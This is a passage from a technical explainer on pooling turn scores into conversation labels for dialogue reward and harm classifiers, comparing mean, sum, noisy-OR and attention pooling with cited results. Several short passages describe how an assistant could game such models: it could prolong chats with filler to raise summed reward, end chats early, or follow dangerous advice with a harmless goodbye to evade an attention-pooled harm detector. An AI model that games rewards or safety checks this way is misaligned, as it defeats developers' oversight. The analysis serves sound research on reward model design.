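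None of these guarantees applies directly to star ratings, because a star rating doesn't count good replies. Still, the average predicted users' preferences well in the information-search conversations discussed earlier, and mean pooling is a sensible first choice for such labels. It also ranks the excellent conversation with one slip (0.73) above the uniformly mediocre one (0.50), an order that min pooling got wrong. However, training on that preference pushes up the slip's score as strongly as the scores of the three good replies.

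### How sums and means treat length

Sum pooling adds the turn scores without dividing by their number:

S = q₁ + … + qₙ

The sum and the mean rank conversations of equal length the same way, but they can disagree when the lengths differ. For example, ten turns of quality 0.5 have a sum of 5.0 and a mean of 0.5, while four turns of quality 0.9 have a sum of 3.6 and a mean of 0.9. The sum ranks the longer conversation higher, and the mean ranks the shorter one higher. If the rater preferred the shorter conversation, the preference loss is 0.51 with the mean and 1.62 with the sum.

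*Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) makes the same point about tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. If every token has a reward of 1, summing the rewards gives a 15-token sequence a score of 15 and a 5-token sequence only 5. The paper instead averages the rewards and multiplies by the typical sequence length, here 10, so both sequences score 10.

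Training can correct the sum's bias toward longer conversations if turn scores can be negative. In the example, subtracting 0.5 from every turn score changes the sums to 0 and 1.6, which puts the shorter conversation ahead. Adding a constant c to every turn score has no effect on the preference loss with the mean, but with the sum it changes the gap between two conversations' sums by c times their difference in length. The data therefore determine the constant with the sum, but it reflects how raters feel about length. It acts as a penalty on every turn if raters usually prefer shorter conversations and as a bonus if they prefer longer ones, so an acceptable reply may get a negative score in the first case and filler may get a positive score in the second.

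The mean has the opposite limitation, because it can't represent length. If one assistant solves a problem in three turns of quality 0.8 and another takes twelve turns of the same quality, both conversations average 0.8. If raters prefer the shorter one, the model can fit that preference only by lowering the scores of whatever is common in long conversations, such as clarifying questions. The mean also penalizes small courtesies. A "You're welcome" of quality 0.5 after four replies of quality 0.9 lowers the average to 0.82, though few people would think it made the conversation worse.

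The two rules also give conversations different weight in training. With the sum, every turn receives a gradient of the same size, so a ten-turn conversation has two and a half times the total influence of a four-turn one. With the mean, each turn's gradient is divided by the number of turns in its conversation, so a turn in a short conversation counts for more. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a similar choice in the loss that trains the language model itself. Averaging over all tokens in a batch gives long responses more weight, while averaging within each response first gives every response the same weight. This choice can determine whether the model's answers become concise or rambling.

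Using the scores as turn rewards can bring the length bias back. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the sum of rewards over a conversation. If a developer trains the reward model with mean pooling and the scores are all positive, the assistant can increase its total reward by prolonging the conversation with mediocre turns.

### Dialogue systems that add up turn rewards

Developers of dialogue systems have mostly used the sum rather than the mean to learn turn rewards, because reinforcement learning already works with sums. Many sets of turn rewards have the same sum, so a conversation label isn't enough to determine which set is right.

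GELI, the 2024 system of Lee and colleagues discussed at the start, addresses this with a second signal. Its loss is

L = λ × (rating − sum of turn rewards)² + (1 − λ) × (facial signal − turn reward)²

where the second part is averaged over turns and the facial signal is 1 if the listener's face showed positive feeling and 0 otherwise. The conversations are too long to process in full at every training step, so the method estimates each sum from a random sample of turns.

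The squared error on the conversation rating gives every turn the same gradient. Without the facial signal, the turn rewards stayed close to their mean, with a variance of 0.023 compared with 0.078 for the combined method. A sum also suits this label poorly, because there is no reason to expect a rating of positive feeling to double when a conversation is twice as long.

Lee and colleagues then used the turn rewards to train Llama 2, an open language model, and asked crowd workers which replies met various criteria. For three of these criteria, the table shows the percentage of cases in which workers chose each system's reply.

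| System | Positive feeling | Would use again | Makes sense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 without further training | 26.7 | 28.0 | 80.3 |
| Trained on the sum alone | 16.3 | 11.3 | 69.0 |
| Trained on faces alone | 25.3 | 26.0 | 90.0 |
| Trained on both (GELI) | 44.3 | 41.7 | 80.7 |
| The person in the recording | 16.3 | 17.3 | 85.3 |

Training on the sum alone made the model worse than no training. The combined method improved it on two of these criteria and left the third unchanged. The last row is a reason for caution, since workers liked the real person's replies less than the untrained model's. The workers were reading transcripts of casual speech full of "um" and "yeah", so the ratings may partly measure how polished the text was.

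The follow-up *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* prompts a language model to divide the rating among the turns so that the scores add up to it. The text-only version had a squared error of 25.0, compared with 172.2 for the best earlier sum, but its average turn score was 0.001 lower when the listener looked pleased. Training on its scores still improved the dialogue model. Workers said they would use the trained model again in 20.0% of cases, compared with 16.3% for the untrained model and 2.3% for one trained on the plain sum. Either facial expressions are a poor test of turn scores, or scores can be useful as rewards without matching listeners' immediate reactions.

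In task-oriented dialogue, Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2022) used a sum in *[CASPI] Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented Dialogue*. Their data are about 10,000 conversations between tourists and information clerks. Ten partly trained models write alternative replies for these conversations, and an automatic metric scores each resulting dialogue on whether it offers the right hotel or train, answers the user's requests and resembles the clerk's wording. The reward model gives each turn a number between 0 and 1, adds these up to get R, and predicts the preference for dialogue A over dialogue B as

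R(A) / (R(A) + R(B))

Training fits this ratio to the same ratio computed from the metric's scores. Because turn rewards can't be negative, an extra turn can't lower R, so the model can't learn a fixed penalty per turn. Training doesn't require the two dialogues to have the same number of turns.

The ratio can help the model learn low scores for turns that occur in every dialogue. Such turns pull the prediction towards one half, so the model can often fit clear preferences better by scoring them near zero. For example, if two dialogues have sums of 2 and 1, the prediction is 2/3, or 0.67. Adding a goodbye worth 1 to both changes it to 3/5, or 0.60. The usual preference loss depends on the difference between sums, so the goodbye would cancel out and its score could be anything. The ratio's effect may help explain the one example that Ramachandran and colleagues show, in which the booking turn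 has the highest reward and the closing pleasantry has one about ten times lower.

Ramachandran and colleagues used the turn rewards to weight the recorded turns when training a dialogue model. On a combined measure of task success and wording, the weighting raised one existing system from 97.8 to 108.1 and a smaller one from 83.6 to 100.7. The measure is nearly the same as the metric that supplied the preferences, so some gain was to be expected. With little training data, the assistants sometimes gave long-winded replies full of unrequested information, or booked a taxi before asking for the destination. The researchers attribute these faults to gaps in the metric. A reward model will reproduce the flaws in a label even if it divides that label accurately among the turns.

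The most recent of these systems has the best evidence that additive turn scores can locate good and bad turns. *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a language model, one fixed and one in training. A token's reward depends on how much more likely the token is under the trained copy than under the fixed one. The method adds the token rewards in each turn to get a turn score, adds the turn scores, and passes the total through the logistic function to predict the conversation's outcome.

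The raw sums rank conversations reasonably well, but their scale drifts during training. A second version therefore uses the turn scores only to divide up the actual outcome. Turn t receives

outcome × exp(sₜ/η) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/η)

where sₜ is its score and η is a temperature. In a fully successful conversation with turn scores of 2, 0 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives rewards of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The rewards always add up to the outcome, so extra turns can't increase the total. But a bad turn in a successful conversation still gets a positive reward, and every turn of a complete failure gets zero, including any good ones.

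Wang and colleagues trained a small language model with simulated users on three tasks. For one of their training algorithms, the table gives the percentage of correct answers in mathematics tutoring, the overlap with a target text in document writing, and a diagnosis score in medical advice.

| How turns are rewarded | Tutoring | Writing | Medical advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole outcome to every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
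| Random shares, equal on average | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares chosen by a language model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Learned turn scores | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Outcome divided by learned scores | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Giving each turn an equal share of the reward worked about as well as copying the outcome to every turn, so dividing up the reward didn't help by itself. The learned scores helped clearly in writing and somewhat in medical advice, but they helped in tutoring only after normalization.

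Three experts also picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. The raw turn scores matched 47 of these 64 picks and the normalized scores matched 48, while random choices would match 16. Normalizing can't change the order of the turns in a conversation, so the two results differ only because the models were trained separately. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a much larger model that read the conversations directly, matched 58. The chance level of one in four suggests that the conversations had about four turns each. The recordings in the GELI study averaged 159 turns, so one rating could be divided among them in far more ways, and the same method might be much worse at identifying the best and worst turns there.

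## Noisy-OR pooling

Mean pooling gives up the rule that one harmful turn makes a conversation harmful. Noisy-OR pooling keeps that rule and, unlike max pooling, still uses every turn score. Under the standard assumption, a conversation is harmless only if all its turns are harmless. Turn t is harmless with probability 1 − pₜ. If the turns are independent, the probability that all of them are harmless is the product of these numbers, and in every other case the conversation is harmful:

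P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

For the bathroom conversation, the product is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.29, so P = 0.71. This is higher than the highest turn score, 0.60, because each of the other four turns adds a small chance of harm.

Noisy-OR and the maximum agree when every score is exactly 0 or 1, but they can differ when scores fall in between. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluate the Malignancy of Pulmonary Nodules*, estimate a patient's risk of lung cancer from several nodules in a scan. In their example, two nodules each have a 50% chance of being malignant. Doctors would put the patient's risk well above 50%. Noisy-OR gives 75%, while the maximum gives 50%.

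The independence assumption applies to the uncertainty that remains about each turn, given the text of the turns. Two turns can share a topic without violating it, as long as the remaining uncertainty about one is unrelated to the remaining uncertainty about the other. If both scores reflect the same uncertainty, the formula counts it twice. Some early theory of multiple-instance learning made the stronger assumption that all instances in a bag were statistically independent. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) calls that assumption "very limiting" because it doesn't fit many applications.

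### Origins in diagnosis and object detection

An OR gate is a circuit whose output is on if any of its inputs is on. In the noisy version, each input has only some probability of switching the output on. *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* (2013) traces the idea to work from 1961.

Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, gives two conditions for using noisy-OR. Each cause must have some probability of producing the effect by itself, and that probability must not depend on which other causes are present. In his example, a plant pathologist estimated how likely an apple tree was to grow late in the season after a warm autumn (0.6), after late pruning (0.8) and after both (0.9). The formula predicts 0.91 for both together, given the first two estimates and a base rate of 0.1. Conversations can violate the first condition, for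 example when one turn gives the materials for something dangerous and another gives the procedure.

Maron and Lozano-Perez's *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning* uses noisy-OR in a method called diverse density, which looks for a point close to at least one instance from every positive bag and far from all instances in negative bags. The closer an instance is to the point, the higher its probability, and noisy-OR combines the probabilities within each bag. A single negative instance near the point is enough to bring the point's score close to zero.

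Viola, Platt and Zhang, in *Multiple Instance Boosting for Object Detection*, used the formula to detect people in video conferences. Each bag held overlapping image windows around one person's head, since nobody knew in advance which would be best for training. At a false-positive rate of 10%, their method improved the detection rate by nearly 15% over standard boosting, which treats every window near a head as a positive example.

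### What each label does to the turn scores

The derivative for one turn is the product of the other turns' chances of being harmless:

∂P/∂pₜ = (1 − P)/(1 − pₜ)

This is 0.73 for the toxic mixture and 0.31 for the greeting. The slope of the logistic function, pₜ(1 − pₜ), cancels the denominator, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's unbounded score is simple, as Viola and colleagues showed:

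| Conversation label | Gradient for turn t |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless | pₜ |
| Harmful | −pₜ(1 − P)/P |

With a harmless label, the loss splits into one term per turn:

−log(1 − P) = −log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₂) − … − log(1 − pₙ)

This is the loss the model would have if a reviewer had labeled each turn harmless separately. It corrects every turn's score, whereas max pooling would correct only the highest. Viola and colleagues also tested an older rule that divides the gradient among the instances in a bag, so each instance in a large negative bag gets only a small share. They found this troublesome for object detection, where negative examples far outnumber positive ones.

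When a conversation is labelled harmful, Bayes' rule raises the probability that turn t is harmful from pₜ to pₜ/P. In the bathroom conversation, the mixture's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.85 and the greeting's from 0.05 to 0.07. The size of each turn's gradient equals this increase, 0.25 for the mixture and 0.02 for the greeting. Training therefore moves each score towards what the label implies about that turn, given the current scores and the independence assumption.

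The pressure almost disappears once one turn explains the label. Suppose again that the fourth turn, which advises keeping the window shut, is also harmful and scores 0.10. Its gradient is 0.041 at first. When the score of the turn with the mixture reaches 0.99, P is 0.993 and the fourth turn's gradient falls to 0.0007. A model trained with noisy-OR can therefore miss a second harmful turn, much as one trained with the maximum does. This behavior is realistic, because a label that one turn already explains provides almost no information about the others.

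Noisy-OR is less sensitive than the maximum to bad initial scores. In the earlier example, where the goodbye starts at 0.30 and the mixture at 0.08, a harmful label raises both scores, but the gradient is still nearly four times as large for the goodbye (0.37) as for the mixture (0.10).

### How length changes the prediction

Many small turn scores can combine into a high pooled prediction. The table gives the pooled prediction when every turn scores 0.05, and the score every turn would need, if all were equal, for a pooled prediction of 0.90.

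| Turns | P if every turn scores 0.05 | Turn score that gives P = 0.90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.06 |

Some of this increase is real. The formula used earlier for Jindal and colleagues' safety tests, 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, is noisy-OR with equal scores, and it matched the overall rise in harm between five and seven turns. If each turn independently has a 5% chance of being harmful, 87% of 40-turn conversations contain harm. The prediction is wrong when 0.05 is just the score that an imperfect model gives to ordinary text, or when the uncertainty about every turn has the same source.

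Shared doubt pushes turn scores down in long conversations. Suppose an assistant keeps up the same sarcastic tone for ten turns. One reviewer in five considers the tone harmful wherever it occurs, and the rest never do. A fifth of these conversations get a harmful label, and the correct score for each turn is 0.20. But ten scores of 0.20 give P = 0.89. The loss is lowest when P is 0.20, which requires

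1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.20, so p = 0.022

The learned score is about a ninth of the correct one. With 40 turns, the learned score would be 0.006. If a later conversation contains a single sarcastic remark from the assistant and is otherwise harmless, the model will predict a 2% chance of a harmful label instead of 20%. Max pooling would have learned the right score, because the maximum of equal scores is the same however many there are.

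The length effect also lets a model fit a harmful label without identifying any turn as harmful. Twenty scores of 0.11 give P = 0.90 and a loss of 0.11. Each turn's gradient is then about 0.012, a twentieth of what the toxic mixture received above. A developer who treats scores above 0.5 as harmful would find no harmful turn, although the model assigns a probability of 0.90 that the conversation contains one.

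The same scores would produce a loss of 2.3 in a harmless conversation, so the model can't give them to every turn. It has to detect a feature that the turns of harmful conversations share, such as a risky topic or a hostile user, and score all those turns slightly higher. This is easier for a network that passes information from one turn to the next.

### Tests on speech and sound

The clearest evidence of these problems comes from audio. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-OR Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, trained speech recognizers on 206 hours of talks. The training labels listed which of 39 speech sounds, or phones, each utterance contained, but not their order or timing. The network scored every short frame of audio and pooled the scores with either the maximum or noisy-OR.

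On test recordings, the phone error rate was 40.7% with the maximum and 91.5% with noisy-OR, whose output was mostly blank. A conventional system trained on the phones in their correct order reached 14.9%.

Wang and colleagues describe noisy-OR as "harsh on false alarms" and "lenient on misses". A false alarm in speech usually covers several neighbouring frames, and noisy-OR penalizes each one. In one utterance, the max-pooling system wrongly detected a "th" sound, with seven frames above 0.999. The loss was about 15.5, but noisy-OR would have made it at least 48. Misses add almost nothing to the loss under noisy-OR. The noisy-OR system gave one vowel a score of around 0.02 in all 130 frames of the utterance, which pooled to a prediction of 0.93. That prediction was correct, so the loss provided little further training signal for locating the vowel.

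The gap of 51 percentage points probably overstates how much worse noisy-OR was at locating phones. The decoder left a frame blank unless some phone scored at least 0.5, so it discarded low scores even if they peaked in the right place. The noisy-OR system also needed very different training settings, including an initial learning rate 10,000 times the max-pooling system's.

The second experiment addresses the threshold problem, using the recordings of vehicle and warning sounds described earlier. The two functions were almost equal at predicting which sounds a recording contained, with F1 scores of 50.1 for the maximum and 49.6 for noisy-OR. The noisy-OR system's scores for single moments were again too low to use with the ordinary thresholds. Wang and colleagues then chose the best possible thresholds for both systems using the test data itself. With these thresholds, noisy-OR located sounds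 with an F1 of 40.9 and an error rate of 83.5%, compared with 45.8 and 75.7% for the maximum. Its scores contained information about timing, but less than those of the maximum. Because of these results, Wang and colleagues left noisy-OR out of their later comparison of five pooling functions.

In dialogue, the size of this effect depends on the number of turns. A score of 0.02 in every turn gives a pooled prediction of 0.10 for five turns, 0.33 for twenty and 0.64 for fifty, compared with 0.93 for the 130 frames. In a five-turn conversation, the model must give at least one turn a substantial score to fit a harmful label. In a fifty-turn conversation, a score of 0.05 in every turn is enough for a prediction of 0.92, so noisy-OR is nearly as lenient towards misses as it is in speech.

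Turns are also less repetitive than audio frames, because neighbouring replies usually differ in content, while adjacent frames often belong to the same sound. Doubts about tone, persona or topic can still extend over many turns. Noisy-OR should therefore work reasonably well on short customer-service chats but badly on conversations as long as those in the GELI study.

Length makes localization harder for other methods too. *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) tested several multiple-instance methods on bags of clothing images, and all of them got worse at identifying positive instances as the bags grew.

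### Turn rewards and products of step scores

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(1 − P) = log(1 − p₁) + … + log(1 − pₙ)

Each turn's reward can therefore be log(1 − pₜ), and the rewards add up to the log-probability that the whole conversation is harmless. In the bathroom conversation, the rewards are −0.05, −0.11, −0.92, −0.11 and −0.05, for a total of −1.23. Adding logarithms also avoids a numerical problem that *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) mentions, in which the product of many small numbers becomes too small for a computer to represent.

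Noisy-OR is thus a form of sum pooling, and many sets of turn rewards fit the same label equally well. These rewards can never be positive, so every extra turn lowers the total. Eighteen ordinary turns that score 0.05 each lower it as much as the toxic mixture does. An assistant trained to maximize the total could raise it by ending conversations early.

Reward models for step-by-step reasoning often use noisy-OR in a different form, multiplying the probabilities cₜ that each step t is correct. If the steps are independent, this product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. One minus the product is the noisy-OR of the error probabilities pₜ = 1 − cₜ.

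According to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), multiplying scores is generally acceptable if each score is the probability that one particular step is correct. Some reward models instead learn the chance of eventually reaching the right answer from a given step, which developers estimate by completing the solution many times. Those scores depend on one another, so multiplying them counts the same evidence repeatedly. For such models, selecting solutions by the last score alone worked significantly better than using the product or the minimum. Multiplying would cause the same problem in a dialogue model whose turn scores predict how the conversation will end.

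For scores that do refer to single steps, the choice between product and minimum may matter little. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) cites earlier work that found the two comparable. But these studies combine scores from reward models that have already been trained, so they don't show what scores a model would learn if the product were used during training.

With helpfulness scores, the product can rank a conversation with one bad turn above a uniformly mediocre one, as raters do, whereas the minimum ranks it below. The conversation with qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 has a product of 0.15, and the mediocre one has a product of 0.06. But a conversation of twenty excellent turns, each of quality 0.9, has a product of only 0.12, so it ranks below the four-turn conversation with the bad turn.

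### Leak terms, normalization and grouping

A leak term gives the harmful label a possible cause outside the turns:

P = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₀ is the probability of a harmful label when no turn is harmful. Henrion recommends such a base rate because no model includes every possible cause. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) implements it as an extra cause that is always active.

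Liao and colleagues added a leak because their system sometimes failed to detect a malignant nodule. Without the leak, training would raise the scores of the benign nodules the system had detected, and therefore of similar nodules in other patients. A reward model that scores only assistant turns has the same problem when the reviewer objected to the user's message.

The leak also corrects for false flags. If reviewers wrongly flag a share f of harmless conversations and miss no harmful ones, the earlier correction for label errors gives f + (1 − f)P, which is noisy-OR with a leak of f. If a reviewer flags a harmless five-turn conversation in which every turn scores 0.01, each turn's gradient is 0.19 without a leak and 0.04 with a leak of 0.153, the false-flag rate that Ivry and Watanabe measured.

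Liao and colleagues compared three pooling methods on 506 test patients, using up to five nodules from each. Even with these small bags, plain noisy-OR had a higher cross-entropy loss (0.4185) than the maximum (0.4090), while noisy-OR with a learned leak had the lowest (0.4060). The differences are small, and they evaluated only predictions for patients, not for single nodules. Adding a leak also doesn't remove the length effect, because small turn scores still accumulate.

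Length normalization removes the effect by replacing the product with a geometric mean:

P = 1 − [(1 − p₁) … (1 − pₙ)]^(1/n)

If every turn scores 0.05, P is now 0.05 for a conversation of any length. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses a geometric mean of step scores to choose among solutions to visual reasoning problems, on the grounds that any low-scoring step still lowers the result. But each step has less influence in a longer solution. With one turn at 0.99 and the rest at zero, P is 0.60 for five turns and 0.21 for twenty. Training on a harmful label would raise the scores of harmless turns, as it does with mean pooling.

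In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) measured how normalization affects reward models' selection of solutions to mathematics problems. He deleted one step from a solution, had the reward model score the shortened version, and put it into a pool of 32 candidates in place of another. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, which tends to raise the product. The selected solution changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of seven reward models and two problem sets, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The difference was statistically significant in 11 combinations.

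The greater stability did not measurably improve accuracy. With a Qwen reward model and the original solutions, the product and the geometric mean each selected a correct answer for 447 of 500 easier problems. On 500 harder problems, the product was right 372 times and the geometric mean 369 times. Zheng cautions that these results don't prove the two rules equivalent.

Grouping deals with shared doubt more directly. The developer groups turns that raise the same doubt, takes the highest score in each group, and applies noisy-OR across the groups. The ten sarcastic turns would form one group with a score of 0.20, so P would be 0.20, which is the correct value. Henrion did something similar in the orchard model. Waterlogging and winter cold had the same effects on the trees, so he replaced them with a single cause whose level was the higher of the two.

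Deciding which turns belong together is difficult. Groups based on topic or near-identical wording are easy to compute, but they may combine two separate breaches, and the lower-scoring one would then get no gradient. If groups are too small, much of the length effect remains. A developer could compare groupings on a few hundred conversations with turn labels by checking whether similar turns get similar scores in short and long conversations.

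## Learned-attention pooling

Averaging counts every turn equally, and the smoothed maximum gives more weight to turns with higher scores. Attention pooling instead uses a small extra network to set the weights, and training adjusts this network together with the rest of the model. Ilse and colleagues apply it to representations, in these steps:

1. The main network turns each reply t into a representation hₜ.
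2. A learned matrix V maps hₜ to another list of numbers, and the function tanh squeezes each of them into the range from −1 to 1.
3. A learned vector c combines these numbers into a raw weight, uₜ = c · tanh(V hₜ).
4. A softmax turns the raw weights into positive weights that add up to 1, aₜ = exp(uₜ) / Σₛ exp(uₛ).
5. The weighted average a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ represents the conversation, and a classifier turns it into P.

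For small inputs tanh is almost a straight line, which limits the patterns that step 3 can capture. Ilse and colleagues therefore also propose gated attention, which adds a second learned matrix G:

uₜ = c · ( tanh(V hₜ) ⊙ σ(G hₜ) )

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Each entry of σ(G hₜ) lies between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the matching entry of the other list, even to nearly zero.

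Attention pooling assumes that how much each turn matters can be learned from the data. It is the weighted collective assumption with unknown weights, and it sets no fixed link between a turn's harm and its weight. In the bathroom conversation, raw weights of 2 for the toxic mixture and 0 for the other turns give the mixture 65% of the weight, and the weighted average of the five harm probabilities is 0.42. If the greeting has the raw weight of 2 instead, the weighted average of the same probabilities is 0.11.

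Ilse and colleagues tested attention on tissue images, treating each image as a bag of small patches. On 100 images of colon tissue, attention classified 90.4% correctly, compared with 86.0% for averaging the patch representations and 84.2% for taking the maximum patch score. On 58 images of breast tissue, the figures were 74.5%, 74.1% and 61.4%, so attention did not clearly improve on averaging there. To show that the weights find the important instances, they give only example images, such as a bag of 13 handwritten digits in which every nine, the digit that made the bag positive, got a high weight.

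### Variants that keep a turn score

A developer who needs turn scores can score each turn before averaging:

P = a₁p₁ + … + aₙpₙ

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, call this conjunctive pooling. The customer-satisfaction model of Song and colleagues, described at the start, averages its utterance predictions this way.

Additive pooling multiplies each representation by its weight, scores the result with a classifier f, and adds up the scores:

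S = f(a₁h₁) + … + f(aₙhₙ)

Each of these scores already includes the turn's weight. If that weight is close to zero, so is aₜhₜ, and f gives the turn nearly the same score regardless of its text.

Like the plain average, attention over representations yields a score for each turn, w · hₜ + b, if the classifier is linear up to its final squashing function. The networks of Ilse and colleagues meet this condition because only one layer follows the pooling.

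Keeping turn scores can slightly lower accuracy on the label. *Advancing Multiple Instance Learning with Attention Modeling for Categorical Speech Emotion Recognition* (Mao, Ching and colleagues, 2020) compared the two designs on recordings labeled with one emotion each. Attention over the scores of short segments was right 93.8% of the time on a Chinese data set and 63.3% on an English one. Attention over the segments' features reached 95.3% and 66.7%. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to the second design having more learnable weights. They measured accuracy only for whole recordings, so the comparison doesn't show which design scored segments better.

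### Weight, score and contribution

Attention pooling gives each turn three numbers that are easy to confuse. The weight aₜ is the turn's share of the average, the score pₜ is the estimated probability that the turn is harmful, and the product aₜpₜ is what the turn adds to P.

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages. The assistant gives a vague reply, the user asks again, and the assistant clearly refuses.

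| Turn | Weight | Harm probability | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague reply | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Clear refusal | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.018 |

The pooled probability is 0.048, so the model correctly predicts a harmless label. Nearly all the weight is on the refusal, the better of the two turns. A display that highlights turns with high weights would mark the refusal, and a moderator who took the highlight as a sign of harm would blame the wrong turn.

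Ilse and colleagues expect high weights to mark positive instances only when the bag is positive. But researchers often treat the weights as reliable estimates of instance labels, according to *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (2024).

The contribution is also a poor turn reward, because it depends on the rest of the conversation. If the example had 18 more turns with the same raw weight as the vague reply, the refusal's weight would fall from 0.90 to 0.32, even though its text and score stayed the same. The score is the natural choice for a reward, but the label affects it only in proportion to the turn's weight, so a developer should be wary of scores for turns that had little weight in training.

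### Why a harmless label can leave a wrong score in place

With conjunctive pooling, the model can lower P by lowering a turn's score or by moving weight away from the turn. Wang and colleagues derived the two gradients in their study of sound detection. In terms of the raw weights, they are

∂P/∂pₜ = aₜ

∂P/∂uₜ = aₜ(pₜ − P)

The derivative of the pooled score P with respect to a turn's score is never negative, so a harmless label pushes every score down. The derivative with respect to a turn's attention logit is positive for turns that score above P and negative for turns that score below it, so a harmless label also moves weight from high-scoring turns to low-scoring ones.

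Suppose the assistant in the bathroom conversation recommends diluted vinegar instead of the toxic mixture. The model can't yet tell the two apart and gives the five turns the same scores as before, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05. The reviewer passes the conversation. With equal weights, P is 0.18 and the loss gradient for the vinegar turn is

- 1.22 × 0.20 × (0.60 − 0.18) = 0.10 on its raw weight, and
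- 1.22 × 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.06 on its unbounded score.

Training lowers both the vinegar turn's weight and its score, but it pushes harder on the weight. Once the weight has fallen, the score gets little correction. If the weight reaches 0.01 while the score is still 0.60, and the other four turns share the remaining weight equally, P and the loss are both 0.08. The gradient on the vinegar turn's score is then 0.003, less than a twentieth of what it was. Max pooling would apply a gradient of 0.60 to the same score.

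The model then predicts the right label for the conversation but rates harmless cleaning advice as probably harmful. If a developer uses the turn scores as rewards, the assistant will learn to avoid that advice.

A harmful label instead moves weight towards turns that score above P. This helps if the scores are roughly right. But in the earlier example with the wrong start, the goodbye scores 0.30 and the toxic mixture 0.08. The average is 0.11, so weight moves from the mixture to the goodbye.

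Wang and colleagues found this pattern in a recording that contained speech and bicycle noise but no bus. Their model gave high probabilities for a bus between the fourth and sixth seconds, which produced false alarms there. But it put most of its weight around 8.2 seconds, where the probability was low, so it correctly predicted that the recording as a whole contained no bus. They say that such false alarms were common. The totals are less clear evidence for this explanation, because attention produced 3,309 false alarms on one-second segments, while plain averaging, which uses fixed weights, produced 3,758.

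A developer with harm labels can avoid the problem by using attention only for harmful conversations and the noisy-OR loss for harmless ones. The noisy-OR loss corrects every turn's score regardless of its attention weight, which restores the standard assumption for harmless conversations.

### Tests with a misleading signal

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested whether popular models obey the standard assumption. They built artificial data in which a model can predict the training labels either from the presence of a positive instance or from an easier signal that the assumption forbids. Every negative bag in the training data contains a marker that no positive bag has, but in the test data the marker appears only in positive bags. This change doesn't affect a model that relies on positive instances, but a model that predicts a positive label when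 the marker is missing gets every test label wrong.

A comparable signal could arise in dialogue if testers ended each chat as soon as the assistant said something harmful, because only the harmless chats would then contain a goodbye.

Two more tests use a rule under which a bag is positive only if it contains two kinds of instance, like the materials and the procedure in the earlier example. One again includes the misleading marker. The other omits the marker and changes how often each kind occurs, so that negative test bags contain 35 to 40 instances of a single kind instead of one or two. The table gives the area under the ROC curve on the test data, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive bag above a random negative one.

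| Model | One positive instance is enough | Both kinds needed, marker moved | Both kinds needed, counts changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum of instance scores | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| Pooling layer of Ilse and colleagues | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| CausalMIL, designed for the standard assumption | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| Bag label copied to every instance | 0.998 | 0.732 | 0.180 |

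Raff and Holt describe the pooling layer as the basis of Ilse and colleagues' attention model. In the first test, the layer ranked every positive bag below every negative one, despite perfect results in training. Raff and Holt report that five prominent models fail this test, but they count a model as failing only if it did better than chance in training. One of the five, a Hopfield network, did not, so its test result shows only that it learned nothing.

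The same layer was the only model to solve the second test perfectly, even though the marker was available there too. It can therefore learn the intended rule, but nothing in its design forces it to. The maximum failed that test, as expected, because it can't represent a rule that needs two kinds of instance. Raff and Holt stress that passing a test doesn't prove a model correct. The last row of the table supports them, since copying the label to every instance passes the first test while ignoring the standard assumption.

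They didn't test conjunctive pooling, but it can learn the forbidden signal too. Suppose the goodbye scores 0 and has 99 times the weight of any other turn, and every other turn scores 1. A five-turn chat with a goodbye then gets P = 4/103, or about 0.04, and a chat without one gets P = 1. If only harmless chats contain a goodbye, these predictions are nearly perfect, even though a toxic mixture and a greeting both score 1. With max pooling, the same scores would give every chat P = 1, and the loss on the harmless chats would be very large.

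Such a model is also easy to exploit. Raff and Holt mention attackers who add harmless content to a malicious file so that antivirus software doesn't detect it. An added turn can similarly lower P under attention pooling, though not under max pooling. An assistant trained to keep P low could therefore learn to follow dangerous advice with a harmless turn, such as a goodbye.

### Can attention pooling learn turn labels?

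Jang and Kwon address this question with theory. They ask whether a model that learns to predict bag labels well must also learn to predict instance labels well, and they state these results:

| Pooling | Instances independent | Instances may depend on one another |
| --- | --- | --- |
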